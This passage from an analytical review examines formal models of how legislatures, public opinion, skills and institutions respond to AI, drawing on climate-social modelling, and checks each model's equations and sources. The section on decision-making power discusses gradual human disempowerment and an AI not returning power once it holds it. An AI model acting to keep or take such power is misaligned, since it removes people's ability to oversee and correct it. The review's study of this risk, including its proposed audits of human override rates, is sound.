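| GATE | Legislatures, courts, public opinion, inequality | Taxes on chips, caps on training runs, people's patience (the discount rate) | Barriers to changing jobs, in the assumption that nobody finds other work; fear of regulation, in the planner's doubts |
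| Davidson | Legislatures, public opposition | Growth of AI spending before and after people notice AI | Reorganisation of firms, in the definition of what AI can readily do |
| AI Futures Project | Legislatures, households, jobs outside AI research | Growth of computing power and research staff | Export controls and planning rules for data centres, in the forecast of computing power |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Legislatures and public opinion as variables | The number of human researchers; computing power in the simpler versions | Company rules and work habits, in the measured effect of AI on research |

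### Why an adjustment cost cannot stand in for a legislature

Regulation and adjustment costs both slow investment, so representing regulation as a higher adjustment cost can work for a single forecast in which the law slows investment by a known amount. This approach fails when the law depends on how AI affects people.

In GATE, an adjustment cost raises the price of new chips above normal by a factor that depends only on how fast the stock of chips is growing. If AI put half of all accountants out of work and then missed a huge fraud, this factor would stay the same as long as the stock kept growing at the same rate, even if there were mass protests. A real parliament might require a human signature on every set of accounts, which would restrict the use of AI without making chips more expensive. It might also do nothing for five years and then pass a ban within weeks. And it can speed AI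 up, for instance by subsidising data centres, which no positive adjustment cost can represent.

Even a very simple model of a legislature needs an equation for how strict the rules are:

dr/dt = [r*(u, s, o) − r] / τ

Here r is the strictness of the current rules, r* is the strictness that legislators would choose given unemployment u, accidents s and public opinion o, and τ is the institutional lag. Climate researchers have built models in which policy responds this way. A GATE user could roughly estimate u in the version where displaced workers never find another job, but GATE has no variable for accidents or opinion. GATE's planner also foresees the next 160 years, which would fit poorly with legislators who react to recent events.

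Potlogea and Ho raise the fair objection that modellers who keep adding obstacles until growth looks reasonable may only be forcing the model to give the answer they expected. But a legislature differs from other obstacles because it can speed up automation as well as slow it down. Suppose a government pays generous benefits to people who lose their jobs to AI. If the model includes a legislature that responds to voters, the benefits could reduce the demand for restrictions, and automation might then go faster. A model with only a fixed adjustment cost leaves out this effect of benefits on opposition to AI.

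## How did climate researchers make policy and public opinion part of a model?

Like GATE, most climate models have long taken policy as given, even though future warming depends mostly on emissions and emissions depend on policy. A physical climate model starts from a fixed emissions scenario and calculates the warming. An energy model starts from a target, such as 2 °C, and finds the cheapest energy mix that meets it. DICE, the integrated assessment model that the economist William Nordhaus introduced in 1992, does calculate a policy, but it is the policy an ideal planner would choose for the whole world.

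*Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore, Lacasse and colleagues, *Nature*, 2022) describes a model in which policy depends on public opinion. Governments act only when enough people want them to, and nobody in the model looks for the best policy.

Making policy part of the model is not always an improvement. Frances Moore, the lead author, told Roberts in *Fran Moore on how to represent social change in climate models* that a minister who asks what a carbon tax would do needs a model that lets the user set the tax. But a city planning its flood defences needs to know which emissions path is likely, and a model that takes policy as given cannot estimate that.

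### Eight feedbacks and six components

Moore and colleagues listed possible feedbacks at a four-day interdisciplinary workshop, then searched the literature in psychology, economics, sociology, law, political science and engineering for evidence for or against each one. They kept eight, which the article describes under seven headings. Two of the feedbacks, conformity and falling costs, operate in two parts of the model.

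| Feedback | How it works | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Social conformity | People move towards the opinions and habits of those around them | Many studies of norms and behaviour |
| Perception of climate change | Unusual warmth convinces people that the climate is changing | Many studies, though party loyalty affects how people interpret the weather |
| Political interest | A policy creates groups that defend it, or provokes established firms to fight it | Case studies, such as wind power in Texas |
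| Credibility | Supporters who change their own behaviour persuade others more easily | Studies of solar-panel campaigners and climate researchers |
| Expressive force of law | A new law signals what society approves of, and opinion follows | Studies of smoking bans and same-sex marriage |
| Falling costs | Clean technology gets cheaper as people install more of it | Estimates for 11 technologies, many of them a 2 to 20 percent fall per doubling of capacity |
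| Temperature and emissions | Warming changes economic output and energy use | A central estimate of 3.1 percent lower emissions per degree |

The evidence on the expressive force of law is especially hard to interpret. The law professor Michael Livermore, who interviewed Moore for *Free Range Podcast* (2022), pointed out that a change in society may produce both the new law and the new opinions. Opinion can also turn against a ruling, as it did after the US Supreme Court's abortion decision in *Roe v. Wade*. Moore replied that the feedback from law to opinion has a strength of zero in some runs. Those runs cover the possibility that laws don't affect opinion, but the article's diagram shows the feedback only as reinforcing, so a backlash like the one after *Roe* is missing.

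The feedbacks connect six components. The cognition component turns the weather into perceived evidence about climate change. The opinion component divides the population into supporters, neutrals and opponents of climate policy, and the adoption component tracks how many people in each group take up a typical climate-friendly behaviour. The policy component has one variable, the carbon price that emitters pay per tonne of carbon dioxide. The emissions component subtracts the effects of policy and behaviour from an emissions path with no climate policy, and the climate component calculates the resulting temperature.

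### One loop, step by step

One of the loops runs from opinion to policy, then to behaviour and back to opinion. The equations and numbers here are a simplified illustration, and the published model has many more terms. Let M be the share of supporters minus the share of opponents. Each year the carbon price P changes by

ΔP = k · (M − b) if M > b

where b is status quo bias, the tendency of political institutions to leave things as they are, and k sets the speed. If M lies between −b and b, the price stays where it is. Below −b it falls by the same rule. A higher b therefore means that a policy needs a larger majority and also that it changes more slowly afterwards.

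Suppose b is 0.20 and k is $100. With 45 percent in support and 30 percent opposed, M is 0.15, which is below b, so the price stays the same. If support rises to 50 percent and opposition falls to 25 percent, M is 0.25 and the price rises by $5 a year, or $20 over four years.

A higher carbon price makes climate-friendly behaviour cheaper by comparison. The share of people who adopt it follows a logistic curve,

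a = 1 / (1 + eᶜ)

where c is the net cost of adopting. If the extra $20 lowers c from 2 to 1, adoption rises from 12 to 27 percent.

Adoption then affects opinion, because supporters who practise what they preach are more convincing. If q₀ is their persuasive force when none of them adopt, and d is the strength of the credibility effect, their actual persuasive force is

q = q₀ · (1 + d · a)

With d at 1, the rise in adoption makes supporters about 13 percent more persuasive. They win over neutral people faster, so M grows and the carbon price rises faster. If b had been 0.30, the price would never have moved and the loop would not have started.

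In test runs with parameters that Moore and colleagues chose to produce tipping points, the credibility effect could cut emissions to zero by 2100. Almost all of the reduction came through policy, because changes in behaviour alone reduce emissions little. Even the COVID-19 lockdowns temporarily cut global carbon dioxide emissions by only 9 to 17 percent, while emissions in the model almost double by 2100 without policy. When the researchers later restricted the parameters to values that fitted historical data, the conditions for this kind of tipping were uncommon.

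### What the historical data narrowed down

To choose realistic parameters, Moore and colleagues simulated the years 2013 to 2020 with the opinion, policy and cognition components 20,000 times, varying nine parameters. They compared the results with opinion surveys and carbon prices in nine rich OECD countries, and gave more weight to the parameter values that fit the data better. In the better-fitting runs, people mixed mostly with those who agreed with them, changed their minds slowly and paid little attention to the weather. The researchers learned less about politics from the data, though they found some evidence of status quo bias.

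To model how carbon prices affect emissions, the researchers relied on evidence from Sweden, which has had the world's highest carbon price for decades. One study estimated that the price had reduced emissions by 12.5 percent in 2005. The estimate suggested that a carbon price has a small immediate effect, but did not show how long the effect lasts.

The researchers also left out one year of data at a time and predicted it from the others. The typical error was $2.50 for the carbon price and 5.4 percentage points for the share of people who were neutral or opposed. This test is fairly easy because opinion and prices changed slowly and most of the omitted years fell between years with data. It provides little evidence about whether the model can predict a sudden change in 2040.

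The survey question is another weakness. The Pew Research Center asked whether climate change was a major threat, a minor threat or no threat, and the model counts these answers as support for climate policy, neutrality and opposition, respectively. Someone can consider climate change a major threat and still vote against a fuel tax, so the model probably starts with too many supporters.

### 100,000 runs

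Moore and colleagues then ran the whole model 100,000 times from 2020 to 2100, varying 22 parameters. They took half of these from the comparisons with historical data and the other half from plausible ranges, nearly always treating every value in a range as equally likely. They then used a statistical procedure to group runs with similar policy and emissions into five clusters. The warming figures are relative to 1880–1910 and are for each cluster's average emissions path.

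| Cluster | Share of runs | Warming, 2091–2100 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal path | 48.4% | 2.3 °C | Emissions peak in the early 2030s and reach zero by 2080 |
| Aggressive action | 28.2% | 1.8 °C | Support spreads quickly, and emissions reach zero by 2060 |
| Technical challenges | 18.0% | 3.0 °C | Policy is much the same as on the modal path, but clean technology stays expensive |
| Delayed recognition | 3.6% | 3.1 °C | Opinion and institutions respond slowly, and emissions peak around 2050 |
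| Little and late | 1.8% | 3.6 °C | Opposing groups rarely mix, and policy has to wait until after 2080 |

Without climate policy, warming in the model reaches 3.9 °C. The modal path and the "technical challenges" path have the same carbon prices but end 0.7 °C apart because of differences in technology.

The researchers also ranked the parameters by how well they predicted the carbon price in 2030 and total emissions to 2100. The most important ones described how easily people persuade one another, how much opposing groups mix, how responsive political institutions are, how people perceive the changing climate, and how well clean technology works. The adoption parameters hardly distinguished one cluster from another.

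The shares in the table are not ordinary probabilities, because they would change, perhaps substantially, with different ranges for the 11 parameters that had no historical data. Moore and colleagues point out that emissions on the modal path resemble independent estimates of what current policies and pledges will achieve, although the model uses no data on either. For 2050, the model gives 30 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, within the estimated range of 23 to 40 billion. For 2030, it gives 38 billion, a little above the estimated range of 30 to 36 billion.

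### Carbon prices and the rest of the world

A carbon price is a narrow measure of climate policy. The historical data cover carbon taxes and emissions trading but leave out fuel standards, subsidies for renewable energy and other rules. Moore told Roberts that nobody had converted all of these into an equivalent carbon price, so the model could match only how fast explicit prices had changed. In these data, a government that replaced a carbon tax with subsidies would appear to be abandoning climate policy.

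The policy component represents the OECD, and the model treats other countries even more simply, by having them make the same emissions cuts a fixed number of years later. Public opinion in China or India therefore has no effect, although countries outside the OECD produce most of the world's emissions. *Implications of regional variations in climate change vulnerability and mitigation behaviour* (Punnavajhala, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) divides a model of this type into five world regions, which makes it a more natural starting point for studying regional differences.

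The choice of feedbacks also favours rapid change. Moore said in the same interview that the team "built a model to be tippy" because they were looking for tipping points. They left out public backlash against carbon prices that rise too quickly, though she thought it was probably important. Each run also keeps its parameters fixed for eighty years, so it cannot represent a country reforming its political system.

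### Later work with the model

In *Climate variability introduces uncertainty into future emissions pathways*, Larson, Keys and colleagues (2026) used the same model to study natural swings in temperature. They changed the starting share of supporters from 71 percent to a range of values centred on 50 percent. The typical run still reached a stable majority for climate policy by about 2040, so the original result does not depend entirely on the generous starting share.

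In Larson and colleagues' model runs, an unusually warm or cold decade from 2025 to 2034 moved the date of net-zero emissions forwards or back by about three years. In a set of runs with volcanic eruptions, including one in 2030 as large as Tambora's in 1815, emissions reached net zero nearly ten years late. The cooling lasted only a few years, but it reduced support for climate policy while clean technology was still getting started. The researchers describe these results as illustrations of a mechanism rather than forecasts, and the runs don't test the model against new data.

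Other equations can give quite different paths. Van den Berghe's master's thesis at Delft, *Atmospheric temperature and public support for climate policy* (2026), joined DICE to a simpler model of opinion. Support for climate policy eventually reached 100 percent in every run, which is unlikely in any real country. The path of support still affected warming, which stayed below 2 °C when support rose quickly but was high when support fell before recovering. Beckage, Moore and Lacasse (2022) warn in their review of the field, *Incorporating human behaviour into Earth system modelling*, that small changes in how modellers write down the same theory can greatly change the results. Varying the parameters of one model, even 100,000 times, does not reveal this kind of uncertainty.

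### What carries over to AI

The policy equation would need few changes for AI. In the accounting example, M could be the majority that favours requiring a human signature on every set of accounts, and b could be legislators' reluctance to change professional law. The political interest feedback would also fit, because accountants whose jobs depended on the new rule would lobby to keep it. AI researchers could also include a feedback whose strength nobody knows, as the climate researchers did, and give it a range of values that includes zero.

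AI has no equivalent of the model's climate component. Physicists know roughly how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes, and when Moore and colleagues replaced their climate model with a more complete one, projected warming in 2100 changed by at most 0.2 °C. Emissions and temperature are also measured in units that will be the same in 2100 as they are now. AI capability has no settled unit, developers stop using a benchmark once their systems get close to full marks, and benchmark scores are a poor guide to job losses or accidents. In an AI version of the model, both what people react to and how they react would therefore be uncertain.

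Climate researchers have a longer record of opinion and policy than AI researchers do, but less of it is usable than one might expect. In *Guest post*, an article for the website Carbon Brief, Moore (2022) wrote that she wanted long-term data on opinion, policy and behaviour in many countries, but it did not exist. Her team had only eight years of data to use. For AI systems that the general public uses, the record begins barely earlier than the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and most of the laws are newer still.

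The climate model also includes very little of the economy, with growth built into the no-policy emissions path and no wages or unemployment. That is tolerable for climate policy, but job losses may turn voters against AI. The persuasion equation would also need to change. Carbon dioxide does not affect how people argue about it, but AI systems already write and recommend much of what people read, so the persuasive force q₀ could change along with the technology.

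## What do formal models of institutional and cultural responses to AI show?

In 2026 several researchers published small models in which laws, skills, public trust or decision-making power change as AI spreads. Most have two or three variables, so a reader can check many of the results with a calculator and see how much each one depends on the modeller's assumptions.

### Kim's two S-curves

Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, draws on Perez and on Ogburn's cultural lag to represent the delay in regulation as an area on a graph. One S-shaped curve, S, shows how far the technology has spread. Another, I, shows how much of society the matching rules cover. Both run from 0 to 1:

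S(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.386(t − 1)))
I(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−n(t − m)))

Here t is the number of years since the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The rules reach their midpoint at m = L + D/2, where L is the wait before they start and D is the time they take to go from 10 to 90 percent coverage. The steepness n is 4.39/D. Kim defines the social burden as the total gap between the curves over fifteen years, counting only the time when technology is ahead.

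Kim bases the timing of the rules on the EU AI Act, which entered into force 1.67 years after ChatGPT appeared, with most of it due to apply two years later. In Kim's results, starting a year earlier cuts the burden by 64.2 percent, and halving the length of the rollout cuts it by 30.3 percent. Kim concludes that governments should consider issuing preliminary rules or guidelines early instead of waiting for a flawless law.

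Both percentages follow almost entirely from the midpoints. The area between two such curves is roughly the distance between their midpoints, which in Kim's baseline is 2.67 − 1 = 1.67 years. An earlier start reduces this to 0.67 years, a cut of 60 percent (1 − 0.67/1.67), and a faster rollout reduces it to 1.17 years, a cut of 30 percent. These results differ slightly from Kim's figures because the calculation starts at year 0, when the technology curve is already at 20 percent.

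Kim assumes that the technology reached its midpoint one year after ChatGPT's release and that computing power translates fully into effects on society. The figure 1.386 comes from an estimate that the computing power used in training doubles every six months, but a doubling time doesn't determine when growth will level off, so the midpoint has to be assumed separately. On this curve, the technology had completed 98 percent of its spread by October 2026, which is hard to believe.

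Neither curve affects the other, so a strict law would not slow adoption and a scandal would not bring the law forward. The model also has no variable for the quality of the rules, so a hasty rule counts as much as a careful one. That assumption largely decides whether to wait for a better law. Kim does say that the figures illustrate a general mechanism and are not precise predictions.

### The EU AI Act's new dates

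The timetable Kim used has since changed. An amending law, the Omnibus, moved the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The last two rows of the table apply Kim's formula to these dates.

| Case | Start (L) | Rollout (D) | Midpoint of the rules | Gap between midpoints | Burden |
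|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim's baseline | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 1.51 |
| Start one year earlier | 0.67 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Halve the rollout | 1.67 | 1.00 | 2.17 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| High-risk duties from December 2027 | 1.67 | 3.34 | 3.34 | 2.34 | 2.19 |
| High-risk duties from August 2028 | 1.67 | 4.00 | 3.67 | 2.67 | 2.53 |

The postponement raises the burden by 45 percent for the first group of duties and by 67 percent for the second. It also removes the advantage of an early start over a faster rollout. With the August 2028 date, starting a year earlier would cut the burden by 38 percent, and halving the rollout would cut it by 40 percent. Halving a four-year rollout moves its midpoint one year earlier, the same shift as starting a year earlier.

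The new dates also show that an S-curve describes these duties poorly. In the August 2028 case, Kim's curve has the rules half in place by August 2026, although none of the postponed duties applied then. A duty that binds everyone from a single date goes from 0 to 1 on that date. Shortening the rollout by a year then helps as much as starting a year earlier, so Kim's two-to-one advantage for starting early disappears.

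### Sahoo on governments that lose the ability to decide

In Sahoo's model, unlike Kim's, the variables affect one another. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, builds on Kulveit and colleagues' argument about the gradual loss of human influence. Sahoo expects AI-run information systems to promote whatever causes most outrage, so that governments spend on the latest crisis and neglect prevention. Specialists leave, officials hand more decisions to AI, and they become less able to question its advice. If C is an institution's capacity to challenge and change AI recommendations, then

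C next year = C × (1 − 0.08·D − 0.09·U)

where D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, and U is 1 in a year when the institution leaves its capacity unused and 0 otherwise. D rises with outrage and as C falls, but Sahoo specifies only the direction of these effects. If an institution delegates half its decisions and leaves its capacity unused, C falls by 13 percent a year, and about a quarter remains after ten years.

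Sahoo reports that after 15 to 20 years, C falls too low for institutions to rebuild it. Standard safeguards, such as formal registers for challenging AI decisions, delay this to 25 to 35 years, though one of the paper's charts shows about 25 years, give or take four. Only a redesign of government, with protected budgets for prevention and some decisions reserved for human deliberation, avoids the loss.

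The equation makes the decline inevitable because both terms in the bracket reduce C and nothing increases it. Training or hiring can't restore capacity in the model, and as long as institutions keep delegating a steady share of decisions, C will eventually cross any threshold above zero. Sahoo varied the rate of loss, which moved the date to anywhere between 8 and 50 years, and took the unchanged endpoint as a sign of robustness. But varying that rate doesn't test what would happen if institutions could recover. The chart with the 25-year figure also shows capacity recovering after the full redesign, which this equation can't produce.

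Adding a recovery term keeps capacity, C, from falling to zero. If training restored 10 percent of the missing capacity each year, C would stop falling at 37 percent, even with all decisions delegated and all capacity unused. At that level, the yearly loss of 0.17·C equals the yearly gain of 0.10·(1 − C). That may be too little capacity to govern well, but more training would raise it.

The evidence for the two rates is poor. Sahoo cites a 1989 book for the skills Britain's prison service lost through privatisation, but Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992. One source for the claim that complex skills fade by 10 to 20 percent a month is *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which, judging by its title, is about short-term memory rather than complex skills and presents evidence against decay over time.

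Sahoo also tests the argument on US federal budget data, in which spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. The paper describes the 2007 figure as about 86 percent of total federal spending, which can't be right, because the government spent roughly $2.7 trillion that year. Even with correct shares, the data could support only the claim that crises crowd out prevention, because they don't measure delegation to AI.

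### Skill and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, include learning as well as forgetting. Their model follows human skill H and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, D. With K for the capability of AI, and all three on a scale from 0 to 1, the equations are

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD
dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

People gain skill from the tasks they still do, but learn slowly when they have little skill to build on. A small number ε, 0.01 by default, lets them start learning when they have no skill. They lose skill at rate β as they delegate. They delegate more when AI is better than they are (γ) and when other people are delegating (δ).

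Park and colleagues estimated β from four sets of studies. Students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 for four sessions scored 17 percent lower on a later exam without it than students who had not used it, which gives a β of 0.047 per session. After 12 weeks of working with AI, experienced endoscopists found 21 percent fewer precancerous growths when working without it, which gives 0.02 per week. The other two estimates concern satellite navigation and airline pilots. Park and colleagues acknowledge that one number can always be fitted to one observation, so these cases don't test the equations. The students may also have failed to learn the material rather than forgotten it.

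Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people for 200 steps. Average skill ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but at 0.59 when K was 0.85 and 0.16 when K was 0.90. In the model, better AI can therefore cause a sudden collapse in human skill. The name "enrichment paradox" comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise predator and prey populations. They estimated K by dividing AI benchmark scores by those of human experts, which put GPT-4 already at 0.86 in March 2023.

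The threshold near 0.85 depends heavily on where people start. In the simulations they begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about 10 percent of tasks. At the default settings γ and δ are equal, so delegation grows whenever K is greater than H − D. At this starting point that means any K above 0.70. If people begin with a skill of 0.95 and delegate 2 percent, delegation grows at first only when K is above 0.93. Park and colleagues' supplement reports that from this second starting point skill stays close to 1 for every K below 1. (These runs used the equations without the random variation between people that the main simulations include.)

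Their claim that the loss is practically irreversible also needs correcting. They say that even if AI disappeared, skill would need about 2,000 steps to climb from 0 to 0.5, and they refer to centuries of practice. Solving their equation gives about 92 steps, because learning speeds up as skill returns, and their sensitivity analysis gives a recovery time of 78. With every task delegated and β at its default of 0.03, skill takes 69 steps to fall from 0.8 to 0.1, so relearning is not much slower than forgetting. People stay dependent because of the second equation, in which those with little skill have no reason to stop delegating.

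A rule requiring people to do some tasks without AI can change that. In the simulations at a K of 0.90, applying such a rule to 20 percent of tasks raised people's final skill from 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92 percent more capability, although people still lose more than half of the skill they started with. The US Federal Aviation Administration already recommends something similar, that airline pilots fly by hand more often.

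The main statistical test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds. The skill equation has only three parameters and uses each country's internet use as a proxy for delegation. It accounts for 94.6 percent of the variation in 102 scores from 15 countries. Countries differ from one another much more than they change over time, so a model given their starting levels can fit the data well without explaining the changes. The average for the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that runs PISA, fell by 28 points between 2003 and 2022, and 17 of those points were lost after 2018, a period that includes the pandemic school closures. Because the delegation figures come from data rather than from the model, the test doesn't cover the second equation, which the collapse depends on. Park and colleagues say that current evidence supports their forgetting rates but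 not the threshold.

In a related model from MIT, people have less reason to learn when AI gives them accurate advice. Their learning also adds to what everyone knows, so general knowledge shrinks when they learn less. Moderately accurate AI can still leave people better off, but very accurate AI does more harm than good. This model also has a tipping point. It gives a good reason not to rely on individuals to keep practising, since part of the benefit goes to others. But both models assume that better AI reduces learning, so their agreement is weak evidence that a real tipping point exists.

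### Counting who can decide

A person's skill matters less if nobody asks them to decide. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question when they agree, and a decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose that power by losing any single member.

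A committee of five that votes by majority has ten minimal decisive coalitions, each made up of three members who can carry a vote together. If AI systems replace two of the members, only one of the ten still consists entirely of people. If AI replaces a third member, the AI systems can carry a vote on their own and the people no longer can. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

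Formal models identify three ways people lose power to AI. AI can replace people in decisions, join the group that decides, or control which options people see. The third is hard to detect. If software shortlists three of twenty job applicants and five managers vote on the shortlist, counting only the votes makes it look as if people have complete control. But the managers could not have appointed any of the other seventeen unless the software had shortlisted them, so an analyst would have to include the software in any coalition that could have done so.

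The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This follows from the mathematics of coalitions and uses no data on whether AI is moving society towards that state. Such a coalition could also consist of a few people. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why the loss could be permanent: AI systems might not return power, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many organisations would be expensive. These reasons are plausible, but counting coalitions cannot show how strong they are.

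The model's main contribution is to define something organisations could measure. Boudreaux suggests recording how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks an AI system controls. A falling override rate could mean that the AI is improving or that its users have stopped checking. An accounting firm could find out which by planting errors in the software's work and counting how many its staff catch. RAND is developing "agency audits" that would assess how each new AI model affects human decision-making.

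### Public trust and controversy

Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, ask when public trust recovers after a controversy about government use of AI. For one typical person, their equations are

T next = a·T + (1 − a)·T₁ + b·S
M next = γ·M + α·T + β·S
S = μ + M

T is trust, S is the intensity of controversy, and M is the accumulated memory of past controversy. People partly follow others (a) and partly return to their original level of trust (T₁). Controversy reduces trust because b is negative. A higher γ makes old controversies fade more slowly, β sets how much existing controversy creates more, and μ is the controversy that arises independently of existing controversy.

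Trust recovers if every disturbance eventually dies away, which requires the system's largest eigenvalue to be less than 1 in absolute value. This eigenvalue is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks at each step in the long run. In Lai and colleagues' simulations, the condition holds when γ + β is below about 1. With γ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, about 35 percent of a disturbance remains after ten steps. If β rises to 0.6, the disturbance grows to about 2.6 times its original size in ten steps.

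At the default settings, γ + β is 0.9 and the eigenvalue for the complete system is 0.8999, so trust has almost no effect on whether it recovers. Lai and colleagues chose the parameters, including very weak links between trust and controversy, instead of estimating them from data. The simulations mainly show how controversy behaves when it reinforces itself.

Lai and colleagues also assume that higher trust leads to more controversy, because people pay more attention to systems they rely on. The extra controversy then lowers trust, which makes the feedback balancing. If distrust instead made people quicker to see the next mistake as a scandal, the feedback would be reinforcing and trust would be harder to recover. They acknowledge that the direction of trust's effect on controversy is a modelling choice.

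They conclude that systems with high public trust can be fragile, which may become their best-known result. It follows from the model's linear equations, because the starting level never affects stability in a linear system. Real trust might behave differently at high and low levels. They also warn that recovery doesn't prove fairness, since anger can fade without anyone correcting the injustice that caused it. The model has no regulator, so its rules never change in response to a controversy.

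### How culture spreads by copying and selection

Models of cultural evolution treat beliefs and habits as variants that people copy from one another. Selection means that some variants spread more than others, perhaps because they are useful or because successful people hold them. The simplest version, the replicator equation for two variants, is

dx/dt = s·x·(1 − x)

where x is the share of people who hold a belief and s is its advantage over the alternative. If s is 0.2 a year, a belief that half the population holds gains 5 percentage points a year. At 90 percent it gains only 1.8, because few people are left to persuade. Modellers can represent conformity by making s positive when x is above one half and negative when it is below. The majority view then tends to win, whichever it is.

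AI adds a source of beliefs that is not another person. As a simplified example, suppose 80 percent of people think a human being must answer for a company's accounts, but AI assistants support that view in only 30 percent of their answers. If people take a tenth of their views from AI each year and copy the rest from one another without preference, then

x next year = 0.9·x + 0.1·q

where q is the share of AI answers that support the belief. After ten years, x is down to about 47 percent.

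Developers also train AI on what people write, so q can move. If q closes a tenth of its distance from x each year, the two meet at 55 percent. If it closes three-tenths, they meet at about 68 percent. The outcome depends on how quickly AI systems adopt people's views compared with how quickly people adopt those of AI systems, and nobody has good measurements of either speed.

### What researchers propose to measure

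In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for societies in which people and AI systems interact. They point out that AI takes part in every stage of cultural evolution. Generative models produce new cultural variants, chatbots pass on knowledge, and recommendation systems affect which ideas people see. People also select among AI systems by rating their answers during training and by choosing which products to use.

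| Subject | Proposed research |
|---|---|
| Cooperation, fairness and trust | Experiments that vary the share of AI participants, their transparency and whether they coordinate |
| Machine culture | Tests of recommendation systems that aim for engagement against ones that aim for diversity |
| Language and behaviour | Large experiments on how the wording of a choice affects people and AI |
| Delegation | Repeated games in which people can act through AI agents, with cooperation, honesty and inequality as outcomes |
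| Ways of forming beliefs | Experiments that reward either checking facts or persuading others, then measure trust and misinformation |
| AI development and regulation | Game-theoretic models of AI companies, regulators and users |

Experiments suggest that even simple software can influence a group. In one, a few bots that behaved partly at random helped people in a network coordinate. The evidence on delegation is mixed. Groups facing a shared risk reached their goal more often when members acted through programmed agents, and people bargained more fairly through an agent. But other experiments found that delegation made people more dishonest, especially when they didn't have to request the dishonesty explicitly. It is therefore not yet clear whether a model should treat the effect of delegation on social norms as positive or negative.

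Han and colleagues ask how to connect short experiments like these with cultural change over much longer periods. They suggest, among other things, simulating societies of chatbots, which can go through many rounds of interaction quickly. They note that chatbots often respond to wording in the same direction as people, but can choose particular actions much more or less often than people do. Because each round of copying builds on the one before, these differences could accumulate, and after a thousand rounds the simulated culture might have little in common with a human one.

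## When can fast and slow processes be modelled separately?

A firm can change its bookkeeping fee in a week, while a parliament may need ten years to change licensing law. A model that follows both in detail is hard to build and check, so modellers often separate them. They either hold the slow process fixed or assume that the fast one has already settled. Both simplifications are reliable only under certain conditions, several of which are doubtful for AI.

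### Strong links and weak links

Simon and Ando (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, studied what they called nearly decomposable systems, which are made up of groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. Their example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room will have a single temperature after a few hours, though the rooms will still differ. After several days the whole building will be at the same temperature.

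Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each. Each cubicle's temperature moves towards that of its neighbour in the same room at a rate of 1 per hour, and towards that of one cubicle in the other room at a rate of 0.01 per hour. The temperature difference between two cubicles in a room then halves about every 21 minutes, and the difference between the rooms' averages halves about every 35 hours. It is reasonable to model each room on its own for the first hour, and to use a single temperature for each room over the following week.

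Ando and Simon showed that a modeller can split any nearly decomposable system this way, which justifies ignoring weak links in a study of a single market. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, found that the method's accuracy depends on the strongest link between groups and on how each group is connected internally. A group that nearly splits in two settles slowly, so weak links to other groups have time to affect it before it settles.

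In a 1962 essay, Simon argued that most complex systems, including societies, are nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts are only weakly linked to each other. People in a company, for example, deal mainly with colleagues in their own department. He allowed one exception in the economy, consumption, because households buy from almost every industry. AI could be another exception. If courts, schools, accountants and tax offices rely on the same few AI models, the links between them are no longer weak, because a single update affects all of them in the same week.

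### The two shortcuts

*Isolation and Aggregation in Economics* (Schlicht, 1985) sets two conditions for holding a slow variable fixed. It must change slowly compared with the fast variable, and the fast variable must have little effect on it. Licensing law easily meets the first condition in a forecast of next year's accounting fees, but it could fail the second if falling fees drove accountants to demand a new law.

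Schlicht illustrates the other shortcut, replacing the fast variable by its settled value, with a market in which prices adjust quickly and supply slowly. Here is a version for accountants, with made-up numbers. Let p be the fee and y the number of accountants, both measured as differences from their long-run levels:

dp/dt = −λ(p + y)
dy/dt = 0.1(p − y)

A surplus of accountants pushes fees down at speed λ until p = −y. Low fees then discourage people from joining the profession. Substituting p = −y into the second equation gives dy/dt = −0.2y, so the surplus shrinks at 20 percent a year. The table compares this approximation with the solution of both equations together when fees start at p = −y.

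| Time fees need to adjust (1/λ) | Ratio of the slow timescale to the fast one | What happens to the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 100 | Shrinks at 20.2 percent a year |
| 1 year | 10 | Eventually shrinks at 23 percent a year |
| 10 years | 1 | Becomes a shortage after about 8 years |

The shortcut's estimate is almost exact at a ratio of 100 and about an eighth too low at a ratio of 10. At a ratio of 1, the shortcut does not predict the shortage.

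The economist John Eckalbar found cases in which treating the fast variable as already settled gives wrong results, and concluded that this shortcut works only in "highly unlikely cases". Schlicht (1997), in *The Moving Equilibrium Theorem Again*, replied with a proof for linear systems. If the fast variable settles when the slow one is held fixed, and the simplified slow system is stable, then the full system is also stable, provided the fast variable is fast enough. This answers Eckalbar's general claim, but it doesn't establish how much faster the fast variable must be in a particular case. The non-linear version of the theorem needs extra conditions that restrict its use.

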